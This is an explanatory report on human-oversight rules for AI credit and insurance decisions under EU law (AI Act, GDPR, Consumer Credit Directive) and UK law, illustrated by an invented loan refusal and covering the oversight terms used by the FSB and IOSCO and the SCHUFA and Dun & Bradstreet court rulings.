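# Human oversight requirements for AI decisions in banking and insurance across jurisdictions

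## What does human oversight of an AI decision mean in a bank or an insurer?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in finance means people approving, monitoring, correcting, stopping or reconsidering what an AI system does. Banks use AI systems to check identities, flag fraud and score borrowers, and insurers use them to price policies and assess claims. Lawmakers and financial supervisors in many countries expect people to oversee these uses, but they differ on who should review the AI's decisions, when, and with what power to change them.

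Financial regulators have no single definition of AI. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, notes that most definitions lean towards the OECD's, which describes a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. The paper points out that such broad wording may also cover basic statistical models that the industry has used for many years.

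### One loan application

In this invented example, an applicant named Dana asks a bank for €10,000 over four years through its website. Real lenders arrange the steps in different ways.

The bank first checks Dana's identity. She photographs her passport and her face, and software compares the two pictures. If the match is poor, the bank can reject her automatically or pass the pictures to an employee, who may see that they differ only because she has cut her hair.

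Next, a fraud model compares Dana's application with past frauds, checking, for instance, whether the same phone number has appeared under other names. A score above a threshold freezes the application. An investigator could call her and clear the alert.

A credit model then uses Dana's income, debts and account history to estimate her probability of default at 12%. The estimate is based on the wrong income, because the software that reads her bank statements mistook three months of reduced parental-leave pay for her normal salary. Anyone who looked at the statements could correct the income figure. Checking the 12% itself is much harder, because whether one borrower defaults doesn't show whether the probability was right.

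The bank lends at its standard interest rate only to people who score 8% or lower. People act at this step too, because a credit committee chose that cut-off months ago and so decided thousands of applications that its members will never see. The committee could have added an escalation trigger, a condition set in advance that sends a case to a person, for every score between 8% and 15%, but it did not.

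For applicants over the cut-off, pricing software checks whether charging more interest would cover the risk. Suppose the bank loses 60% of the loan whenever a borrower defaults. Its expected loss on Dana's loan is €10,000 × 0.12 × 0.6 = €720, compared with €480 for a borrower exactly at the cut-off. The bank would need to charge her €240 more in interest, but its price ceiling allows only €150 more. A pricing manager could grant an exception or offer her a smaller loan.

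Nobody reviews the AI's result, and the system sends Dana a refusal about a minute after the application. A credit officer could have checked the result before the letter went out, with the power to override it, meaning to decide against the AI's recommendation.

Dana complains, and an employee opens the statements, notices the parental leave, enters the right salary and runs the model again. The model now gives 5%, and the bank makes the loan.

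An insurer processes a claim much as a bank processes a loan. Software checks the policy, screens for fraud, estimates the damage and proposes a payment. Underwriting, the decision whether to cover someone and at what premium, is similar enough to the credit scoring and pricing steps of a loan that Crisanto and colleagues treat credit and insurance underwriting together as their test case.

### The forms of oversight

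Human-in-the-loop means that a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect. Dana's bank would have had this if an officer had confirmed every refusal before the letter went out. Human-on-the-loop means that the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, a team might monitor the day's refusals and pull out the files that look odd. Human-in-command means that people decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits, as the credit committee did with its 8%, but don't review individual decisions.

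A kill switch lets staff halt the system or restrict what it may do. If the bank finds the parental-leave fault, it can stop automatic refusals within hours and send applications to its officers instead. Contestability means the affected customer can challenge a decision and have it reconsidered, which is how Dana got her loan. A firm can use several of these forms of oversight on the same system.

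Official bodies use the terms for human oversight differently. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, set out six forms of oversight in its June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervisors on 25 May with four levels of human involvement, which a law-firm bulletin on Mondaq reproduces. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the toolkit as non-binding.

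| What happens | FSB draft, June 2026 | IOSCO toolkit, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot act; a person uses or ignores its output at will | Not on the list | Human-in-control |
| The AI acts only if a person approves | Human-in-the-loop | Human-in-the-loop |
| The AI acts and a person can step in | Human-on-the-loop: periodically or where necessary | Human-on-the-loop: the AI acts unless a person disapproves |
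| The AI acts without human involvement | Not on the list | Human-out-of-the-loop |
| People set the AI's autonomy and limits | Human-in-command | Not on the list |
| AI tools help staff to monitor AI | AI-in-the-loop | Not on the list |
| Staff halt or restrict the AI | Kill switch | Not on the list |
| The customer appeals | Contestability | Not on the list |

Only human-in-the-loop means the same thing in both columns. In IOSCO's version of on-the-loop, a person can veto a particular output. The FSB's example is a chatbot that handles routine enquiries alone and alerts staff when it detects frustration or gets more requests than it can handle. Nobody has a chance to veto the routine answers, so a supervisor using IOSCO's list could reasonably class most of that chatbot's work as out of the loop. Human-in-control and human-in-command are even easier to confuse, though they are near opposite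 ends of the range. Under human-in-control, the AI can do nothing by itself, while the FSB intends human-in-command for highly autonomous systems such as AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal.

The mismatch arises partly because the two bodies have different purposes. IOSCO ranks degrees of autonomy so that a supervisor can judge whether a person would notice a fault before it does harm. The FSB gives firms a set of options. It suggests human-in-the-loop where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim, and gives the appeal of a loan refusal as its example of contestability. In the FSB's draft, how much oversight a use needs depends on its materiality (roughly, how much depends on it), risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. The FSB kept that link in the final text of October, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει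 κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

When a bank tells its supervisor that it has "a human on the loop", the supervisor still doesn't know who can stop which decisions, or whether they can do so before the customer is affected.

### Four duties that people confuse

Rules on human oversight can impose any of four duties, and a firm can meet one while failing the others.

One is to design the system so that people can oversee it. In the FSB's draft, this means that staff can assess the outputs and understand what the system can and cannot do. The software might, for example, show a confidence level for each result. If Dana's credit officer sees only "12%, refuse" on the screen, even a diligent officer cannot learn from it about the parental leave. An outside supplier may have built that screen. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that in a 2026 survey of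 UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated highly material. The FSB therefore wants firms to ask, before they buy, how far the supplier has designed the product for oversight.

Reviewing a decision before it takes effect and reviewing it when the customer asks are separate duties. Prior review protects people who would never complain, but staff must spend time on every file, including the great majority that nobody would dispute. Review on request takes far less staff time, but it comes after the refusal and depends on the customer suspecting that something went wrong. Dana might have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate without complaining, and the bank would never have learned about the problem with its income software.

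The remaining duty is to hold a named manager accountable for the system as a whole, though that manager may never review an individual application. Legal 500 reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, discussed senior managers' personal responsibility for AI systems in a speech in October 2026. The FSB's draft similarly states that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable for AI agents, even where machines do most of the monitoring.

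Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had suggested retaining overall accountability was more important than case-by-case review. That view is defensible for running a bank, because someone must have a reason to fix the income software for everybody. But overall accountability helps Dana on the day of her refusal only if the accountable manager has also arranged for somebody to look at her file.

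### Automation bias

Adding a person to the process does not guarantee independent judgment, because the reviewer may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. For example, a credit officer may have eighty refusals to confirm before the end of the day, nearly all of them right. Confirming a refusal takes one click, but overriding it requires a written explanation, and if the loan later goes bad, the officer's name is on it. Even a diligent officer could end up confirming every refusal under these conditions.

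IOSCO, in a passage that Mondaq quotes, warns that human overseers may rely too much on AI and may be unable to oversee some of its processes adequately. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in September 2026 that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" to make human involvement meaningful. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee and adds that the reviewer must have both permission and real power to act in the time available. Crick advises a UK government department on science but wrote in a personal capacity.

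Meaningful human involvement is review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. The FSB's draft also calls for incentive, which the officer with eighty files lacks. It suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions.

### Three kinds of authority

A bank or insurer usually answers to authorities with three different jobs, sometimes combined in one agency.

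Prudential authorities want the firm to stay solvent, so they worry about the credit model as a whole. A model that underestimates defaults can lead a bank to make thousands of bad loans before anyone notices. Crisanto and colleagues list credit, insurance, model and operational risk among the dangers here, and say that a firm's governance framework might need to specify the role of human intervention. The main tool is model risk management, a firm's controls against losses from wrong or misused models. Dana's wrongful refusal matters little to these authorities, since it cost the bank only the profit on one loan.

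Firms doubt that checking individual outputs will serve its prudential purpose for much longer. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records meetings with regulated firms in late 2025, at which participants said that AI agents were putting the idea of a human in the loop under strain. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limiting the output of the system as a whole.

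The job of a conduct authority, such as the FCA, is to see that firms treat customers properly. Dana's refusal matters a good deal to such a body, particularly if the same fault affects everyone who has taken parental leave. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a law firm's account of the FCA's October review of industry practice, lists among the good examples testing outcomes across customer groups and monitoring them once a system is live. The FCA also wants customers to understand their options if something goes wrong. A person who only spot-checks single files would probably miss a pattern across a group, so this kind of oversight needs statistics as well as reviewers.

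Data protection authorities start from the individual's rights over personal information. They often focus on solely automated decisions, in which no person played a part that the applicable law counts as meaningful. They would ask whether the bank used accurate data about Dana and whether anyone with real influence took part in refusing her. A bank with a well-tested model could satisfy its prudential supervisor and still have no good answer to these questions.

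### How often AI decides alone

Nobody has a good count of how many financial decisions AI makes without human involvement. The newest figures come from a Bank of England and FCA survey published on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though Legal 500 warns that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. Among the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

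Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even with planned deployments included. This figure covers only agents. Dana was refused by an ordinary scoring model with a cut-off, which can turn down applicants without an agent.

The 2024 edition of the survey, to which 118 firms responded according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), provides figures by AI use instead of by firm. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55% of uses involved some degree of automated decision-making and about 2% involved fully autonomous decision-making. Roughly a quarter of that 55% were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous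 decisions. This 2% is a share of AI uses, while the earlier 2% is a share of firms, so comparing them doesn't show whether anything has changed.

In a worldwide survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported adopting AI agents, with 29% at the pilot stage and 23% further along, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). That figure measures adoption, not how much the agents decide. A share of uses also differs from a share of decisions, because a credit model that handles a million applications a year and a tool that three analysts open once a week each count as one use.

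## What does European Union law require?

Three European Union (EU) laws would bear on Dana's refused loan. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the firms that build and use certain AI systems to arrange human oversight. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine takes alone. The Consumer Credit Directive lets a borrower ask for a person to step in after a machine has helped to assess her. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and the current consumer credit rules since 20 November 2026, but the AI Act's duties for credit and insurance start on 2 December 2027.

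### Which financial uses are high-risk

The AI Act places its strictest duties for permitted uses on high-risk systems, and two of the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III concern finance. Point 5(b) covers AI systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) or establish their credit score, except systems that detect financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. Lawmakers included credit scoring because, according to Recital 58 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), scores determine people's access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

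Firms can consult the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on borderline cases. The Commission published them on 19 May and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called them a draft on 12 November. Even the final version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national authorities will probably follow the Commission.

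| Use | High-risk in the Commission's draft? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Setting the interest rate in a separate system | No |
| Scoring and pricing in one integrated system | Yes |
| Spotting forged payslips or identity documents | No, if fraud detection is the main purpose |
| Detecting money laundering | No, unless the system also assesses creditworthiness |
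| Handling complaints about a refused loan | No, unless the system scores the customer again |
| Underwriting or pricing life and health insurance, including long-term care | Yes |
| Pricing motor or home insurance | No |
| Deciding health insurance claims | No |

Whether a system is on the list depends on the purpose intended by its provider (the party that develops the system or puts it on the market). Dana's bank therefore could not take its credit model off the list by having an officer confirm each refusal. The Act lets providers exempt systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, but the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate someone from personal data. Credit scoring of individuals nearly always does this. A bank also cannot split one credit decision into small modules and call each of them harmless, because the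 European Commission would assess the combination as a single system. It would treat AI agents that work together in the same way.

The fraud exception in point 5(b) applies even if the lender later uses the fraud model's output in the credit assessment, so the model that could have frozen Dana's application is not high-risk. Point 5(c) has no such exception, so a life insurer's pricing system remains high-risk even if it also has a fraud feature. If that feature is really a separate system, only the feature falls outside the high-risk category.

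Some of the Commission's other distinctions look harder to defend. It would exclude models built solely for leisure or travel loans because it does not consider these essential services, and the provider would have to prove that narrow purpose. But lenders seldom know how a customer actually spends the money. The treatment of health insurance is also odd. A model that sets the premium is high-risk, but one that decides whether the insurer pays for an operation is not, even though the European Commission's *Essential Services* examples acknowledge that its outcome may affect the customer's enjoyment of the policy. Insurance law still applies to such uses, and the European insurance authority has issued an opinion on them.

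### Article 14, item by item

Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, is addressed mainly to the provider. Its first paragraph, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the system to be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, but not the bank's own credit losses, in both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

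Under the third paragraph, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build the measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer (the party that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Item | What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean at Dana's bank |
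|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Staff know that the software copes badly with irregular pay |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | The screen warns officers that a precise 12% may rest on a misread statement |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | The officer sees the income figure behind the 12% |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer can lend to Dana despite the score |
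| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Staff can halt automatic refusals and take over the files |

The items describe what overseers must be able to do, but not how often they must do it, so they don't require a person to approve every decision. The power to "reverse" an output in item (d) presupposes that some outputs will take effect before a person reviews them.

The fifth paragraph confirms this reading. For remote biometric identification, which picks people out by their faces or other bodily features, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers could have required approval of each result for other uses too, but they did so only for this one. (Dana's passport check is not subject to the two-person rule because the Act treats software that only confirms a claimed identity differently.) A lender can therefore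 comply by using human-on-the-loop oversight.

Some forms of oversight are still too weak to satisfy item (d). If the staff at Dana's bank could only switch the whole model off, they could not override it "in any particular situation". A credit committee that sets a cut-off but never looks at a file, which is only human-in-command oversight, would probably not satisfy item (d) either.

### What the bank or insurer must do itself

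Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page as it stood in May 2026, before the summer's amendments, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

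The deployer must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. That duty fits Dana's case poorly, because her salary was relevant but the software misread it. The GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate, addresses her problem more directly.

Many banks build their own credit models. Such a bank is provider and deployer at once and has to meet both sets of duties.

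Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. Most private firms are exempt, but those deploying the credit and insurance systems in points 5(b) and 5(c) are not. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the firm must describe, before first use, how and how often it will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what the firm will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The firm must then notify the authority of the results. A careful assessment at Dana's bank might have listed people on parental leave among the affected groups and led someone to test the income software on their statements.

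Article 86 gives the customer a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the customer considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human makes the decision, but only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. It doesn't entitle the customer to have the decision reconsidered.

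### The start date, and the systems that may never be covered

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them. The EU's institutions signed it on 8 July and published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new Article 113 sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for Annex III systems, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new date does not depend on the standards being ready, so firms should not count on another extension.

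The same article describes a transitional rule that may matter more to borrowers than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Dana's bank could install a credit model in November 2027 and keep it exempt from these duties for years by not significantly changing its design. Banks need to rebuild credit models regularly as the economy and their customers change, which limits the exemption, but the Act leaves room to argue about which changes are significant.

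The postponement also makes it unclear whether customers can use the right to an explanation in Article 86 yet. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, The Legal 500 notes, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right could formally have started in August 2026. However, the rule that makes a credit model "high-risk" is in the postponed part, so a customer who relied on Article 86 today would have trouble showing that it covers any system.

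### How the Act fits onto banking rules

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards and guidance for EU banking supervision, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in a November 2025 mapping exercise that focused on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions and considered the two bodies of law complementary, though it expected banks to need some effort to combine them. It saw no immediate need to issue new guidelines.

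The Act lets financial institutions meet some of its requirements by complying with financial services law. An institution that follows that law's internal governance rules is deemed to meet Article 26's general duty to monitor the system, and it may keep the AI logs with its other regulatory records. For banks that build their own systems, following those rules also satisfies most of the Act's quality management requirements. The Act has no such provision for the duty to assign competent overseers, so a bank can't meet that duty just by showing that it follows the governance rules.

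Under Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank that uses statistical models to grade borrowers when it calculates its capital requirements must complement the models with human judgment and oversight. It must also look for errors caused by the models' weaknesses and document how it combines human judgment with the models' results. A team that does this well has much of the expertise needed for oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. But its job is to keep the bank's risk grades accurate, and a model that is accurate on average can still misjudge a particular group, such as people returning from parental leave.

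Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* warns against reading too much into the EBA's finding, because two laws that don't contradict each other may still not fit together smoothly. The law firm adds that banks can't always tell whether an ordinary statistical technique counts as AI under the Act. Existing financial supervisors may enforce the Act. In Germany, The Legal 500 reports, the financial supervisor BaFin will police AI systems used in regulated financial services, while the Federal Network Agency coordinates the rest.

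### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice reads the right as a prohibition in principle, so a firm can violate it even if no customer objects.

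There are three exceptions. A firm may make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain suitable safeguards. A solely automated decision may use health data and other sensitive data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and safeguards are required in both cases. This restriction often affects life and health insurers.

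Lenders tend to rely on the contract exception, but they may struggle to show that automation is "necessary". Guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 read the word narrowly, so automation isn't necessary if the firm could reach the same goal effectively by less intrusive means. A bank can reply that nobody could answer thousands of online applications promptly by hand. That is a reasonable argument for automating most of the answers, but a weaker one for refusing borderline applicants without human review. Under the same guidelines, a reviewer who merely approves the system's output does not count as human involvement.

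### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from an agency. The agency can then claim that it makes no decision, and the lender can claim that an employee made the final one. The Court of Justice considered this arrangement in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023).

SCHUFA is a large German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a person whom the Court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret and said its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA. OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

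The Court identified three conditions in Article 22. First, there must be a "decision", which the Court read broadly enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Third, the decision must significantly affect the person. On this condition, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

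The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could not get an explanation from either the agency or the lender. The agency said it had decided nothing, and the lender generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score.

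Involving an employee at the lender therefore doesn't necessarily take the case outside Article 22. If the employee nearly always follows the score, the agency has already made the decision that counts under that article. The Court gave no figure for "strongly", but "almost all cases" was enough in the German case. A lender that treats the score as one factor among several, and often lends to people with low scores, has a good argument that the ruling does not apply to its agency. Most disputes will concern lenders in between, and the best evidence will be their records of how often staff depart from the score.

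Dana's bank used its own model, so it could not shift responsibility to an outside agency. The bank needed one of the exceptions for its one-minute refusal, and it would have owed her the safeguards.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

A right to contest a decision is of little use to people who can't find out how the firm reached it, so the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

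A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her and spent years in litigation over the answer.

The Court held that the company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because an ordinary person could not understand either. The Court suggested that telling the person how much different data would have changed the result could be enough.

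For Dana, such an explanation might have read, "With a monthly income €900 higher, your estimated risk would have been 5%, and we lend up to 8%." She would have spotted the wrong salary at once. This kind of explanation also reveals little about the rest of the model, which should ease some concern about trade secrets. If a company still objects, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the trade secret against the customer's right of access. National law cannot automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

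### The Consumer Credit Directive

*Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) replaces the 2008 consumer credit rules. It covers loans of up to €100,000, including very small loans and many "buy now, pay later" offers that the old rules left out, but not mortgages. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a person to review the assessment, as caleaeuropeana.ro's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026) reports.

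Article 18 defines this human intervention as three rights. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can express her own point of view. She can also request a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. The lender must tell her about these rights.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a lender can avoid it by giving a person a real part in the decision. The directive's right to human review still applies in that case, because it covers any assessment of a borrower that "involves" automated processing. However, the borrower has to request the review.

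A directive binds governments, which must turn it into national law before a borrower can normally rely on it against a private lender. Governments had until 20 November 2025 to adopt that law and had to apply it from 20 November 2026. Ireland adopted regulations, S.I. No. 571 of 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), which notes the extra obligations where lenders automate part of the assessment. Germany passed its act on 12 May 2026. Both countries missed the adoption deadline but had rules ready for the application date.

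Along with the right to human intervention, the German act changes the test for granting a loan. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026), an article on a German business site, explains that a lender could previously grant an ordinary consumer loan unless it had serious doubts about the borrower. Now it may lend only if repayment is likely. It must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income and spending, and applicants have a right to an explanation and a review of automated decisions. The stricter test could lead to more refusals, which would give more people a reason to ask for a review.

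### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would replace the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which firms may make them. These conditions are the three existing exceptions, except that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would settle the argument over "necessary" largely in lenders' favour. Customers would keep their rights to human intervention, to state their views and to contest the decision.

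The proposed change to Article 22 of the GDPR is in a separate bill from the amendments that became law in July 2026. The title of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the three regulations it amends, and the GDPR is not among them. The present wording of Article 22 binds every lender unless Parliament and the Council of member states both adopt the separate bill.

### Dana's refusal under all three laws

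Suppose that Dana lives in Germany and that her bank refuses her in January 2027.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A decision without meaningful human involvement | An assessment that involves automated processing | A system intended to assess creditworthiness |
| What the bank needs beforehand | One of the three exceptions | Relevant and accurate data on income and spending | Overseers who can understand, override and stop the system |
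| What Dana can get afterwards | Human intervention, a hearing for her view, a way to contest | An explanation, a hearing for her view, a review of the assessment and the decision | An explanation, where no other EU law provides one |
| If an officer had genuinely reviewed the refusal | No longer applies | Still applies | Still applies |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | 2 December 2027, for new or significantly changed systems |

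In January 2027 the AI Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply. The bank relies on the GDPR's contract exception and tells Dana that software assessed her and that she can ask for a person to review the decision. When she asks, the explanation she receives shows that the assessment used the wrong income, which the GDPR also entitles her to have corrected. An employee reruns the model with the correct income and gets 5%. Dana has a right to the review but not to the loan, so the bank could still have refused her for another good reason.

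Suppose an officer had confirmed the refusal before the letter went out, as the last of eighty files that day. The bank would say that a person had made the decision, so Article 22 did not apply. Dana would say that the officer had only clicked to approve it. Before November 2026, her right to a review could have depended on how that dispute was resolved. Under the directive she has that right in either case, and the dispute mainly affects whether the bank broke the GDPR.

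If the refusal comes in January 2028 and the bank has installed a new model that month, the AI Act also applies. The bank must have assigned competent people to oversee the model, whether or not Dana complains. Article 86 adds little for her because the other two laws already entitle her to an explanation.

Suppose an underwriter consults a model, considers a life insurance application properly and rejects it. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply, because a person made the decision, and the Consumer Credit Directive's right of review concerns credit. From December 2027, Article 86 of the AI Act can require the insurer to tell the applicant what part the model played, but none of the three laws requires the insurer to reconsider.

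## How does the United Kingdom get oversight without an AI rulebook?

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Data protection law lets a loan applicant ask for a person to look at an automatic refusal, and general financial rules hold the bank and its managers responsible for how its lending software treats people. Neither set of rules requires an officer to approve each refusal.

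### The new test for automated decisions

After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22's near-ban on solely automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. The section came into force for limited purposes on 19 June 2025 and in full on 5 February 2026. The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the government thought the old rules were too complex and wanted to remove hurdles for business while keeping safeguards against unfairness and discrimination.

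Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Credit scoring is profiling, so an officer who always follows the score is unlikely to count as meaningfully involved. As in the EU, the rules cover only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as refusing a loan.

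The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it sets a looser test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Parliament did not extend that test to banks and insurers, so an employee who could have stopped Dana's refusal but never opened her file would probably not count as involved in it. On this reading, a lender that relies on human-on-the-loop monitoring still makes most of its decisions solely by machine. Ministers can settle doubtful cases through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve.

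The bigger change is that a British lender no longer needs to meet one of EU law's three exceptions to leave a decision to a machine, as long as the decision uses only ordinary personal data. It needs only a general legal ground for using the data, such as its legitimate interest in assessing borrowers, and doesn't have to show that automation was "necessary" for the contract. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026) describes the reform, together with looser rules on reusing data, as the most material divergence from the EU GDPR since Brexit.

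Stricter conditions still apply to health data and other sensitive data. An insurer may automate a significant decision that uses such data if the applicant has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data involved. Otherwise, the decision must be necessary for a contract or have a basis in law, and the use of the data must serve a substantial public interest. An insurer that combines an applicant's medical answers with data from elsewhere could easily fail the consent condition, because their consent may cover only the answers.

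The Act also bans significant decisions from being fully automated if they rely on a new legal ground, "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes such as preventing crime. If a bank used this ground for its fraud model, a person would have to take part in the decision before the bank turned Dana away as a suspected fraudster. The bank could rely on ordinary legitimate interests instead, but it would then have to weigh its interests against hers.

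### What the customer can still demand

Article 22C requires a firm that makes a solely automated significant decision to tell the customer about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Dana's British bank could refuse her within a minute, but it would need to give her a working way to reach a person who could find that the salary was wrong.

Article 22C sets no standard for the human intervention it requires. Another part of the same section requires police and other law enforcement bodies that postpone these safeguards to reconsider the decision with "meaningful human involvement". Article 22C lacks that phrase, so a bank might argue that a quick look by an employee is enough. That argument seems weak, because a customer can hardly contest a decision with someone who has no power to change it.

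The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, published draft guidance on the new rules for consultation on 31 March 2026 (Stevens & Bolton, 2026). Erskine-Fox describes the draft's approach as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The draft indicates how the ICO reads the Act but is not law. The ICO's older guidance on AI, written for the previous Article 22, says that reviewers need the authority and competence to override a system's recommendation and must not follow it as a matter of routine. Nothing in the new wording suggests that a token review would now be enough.

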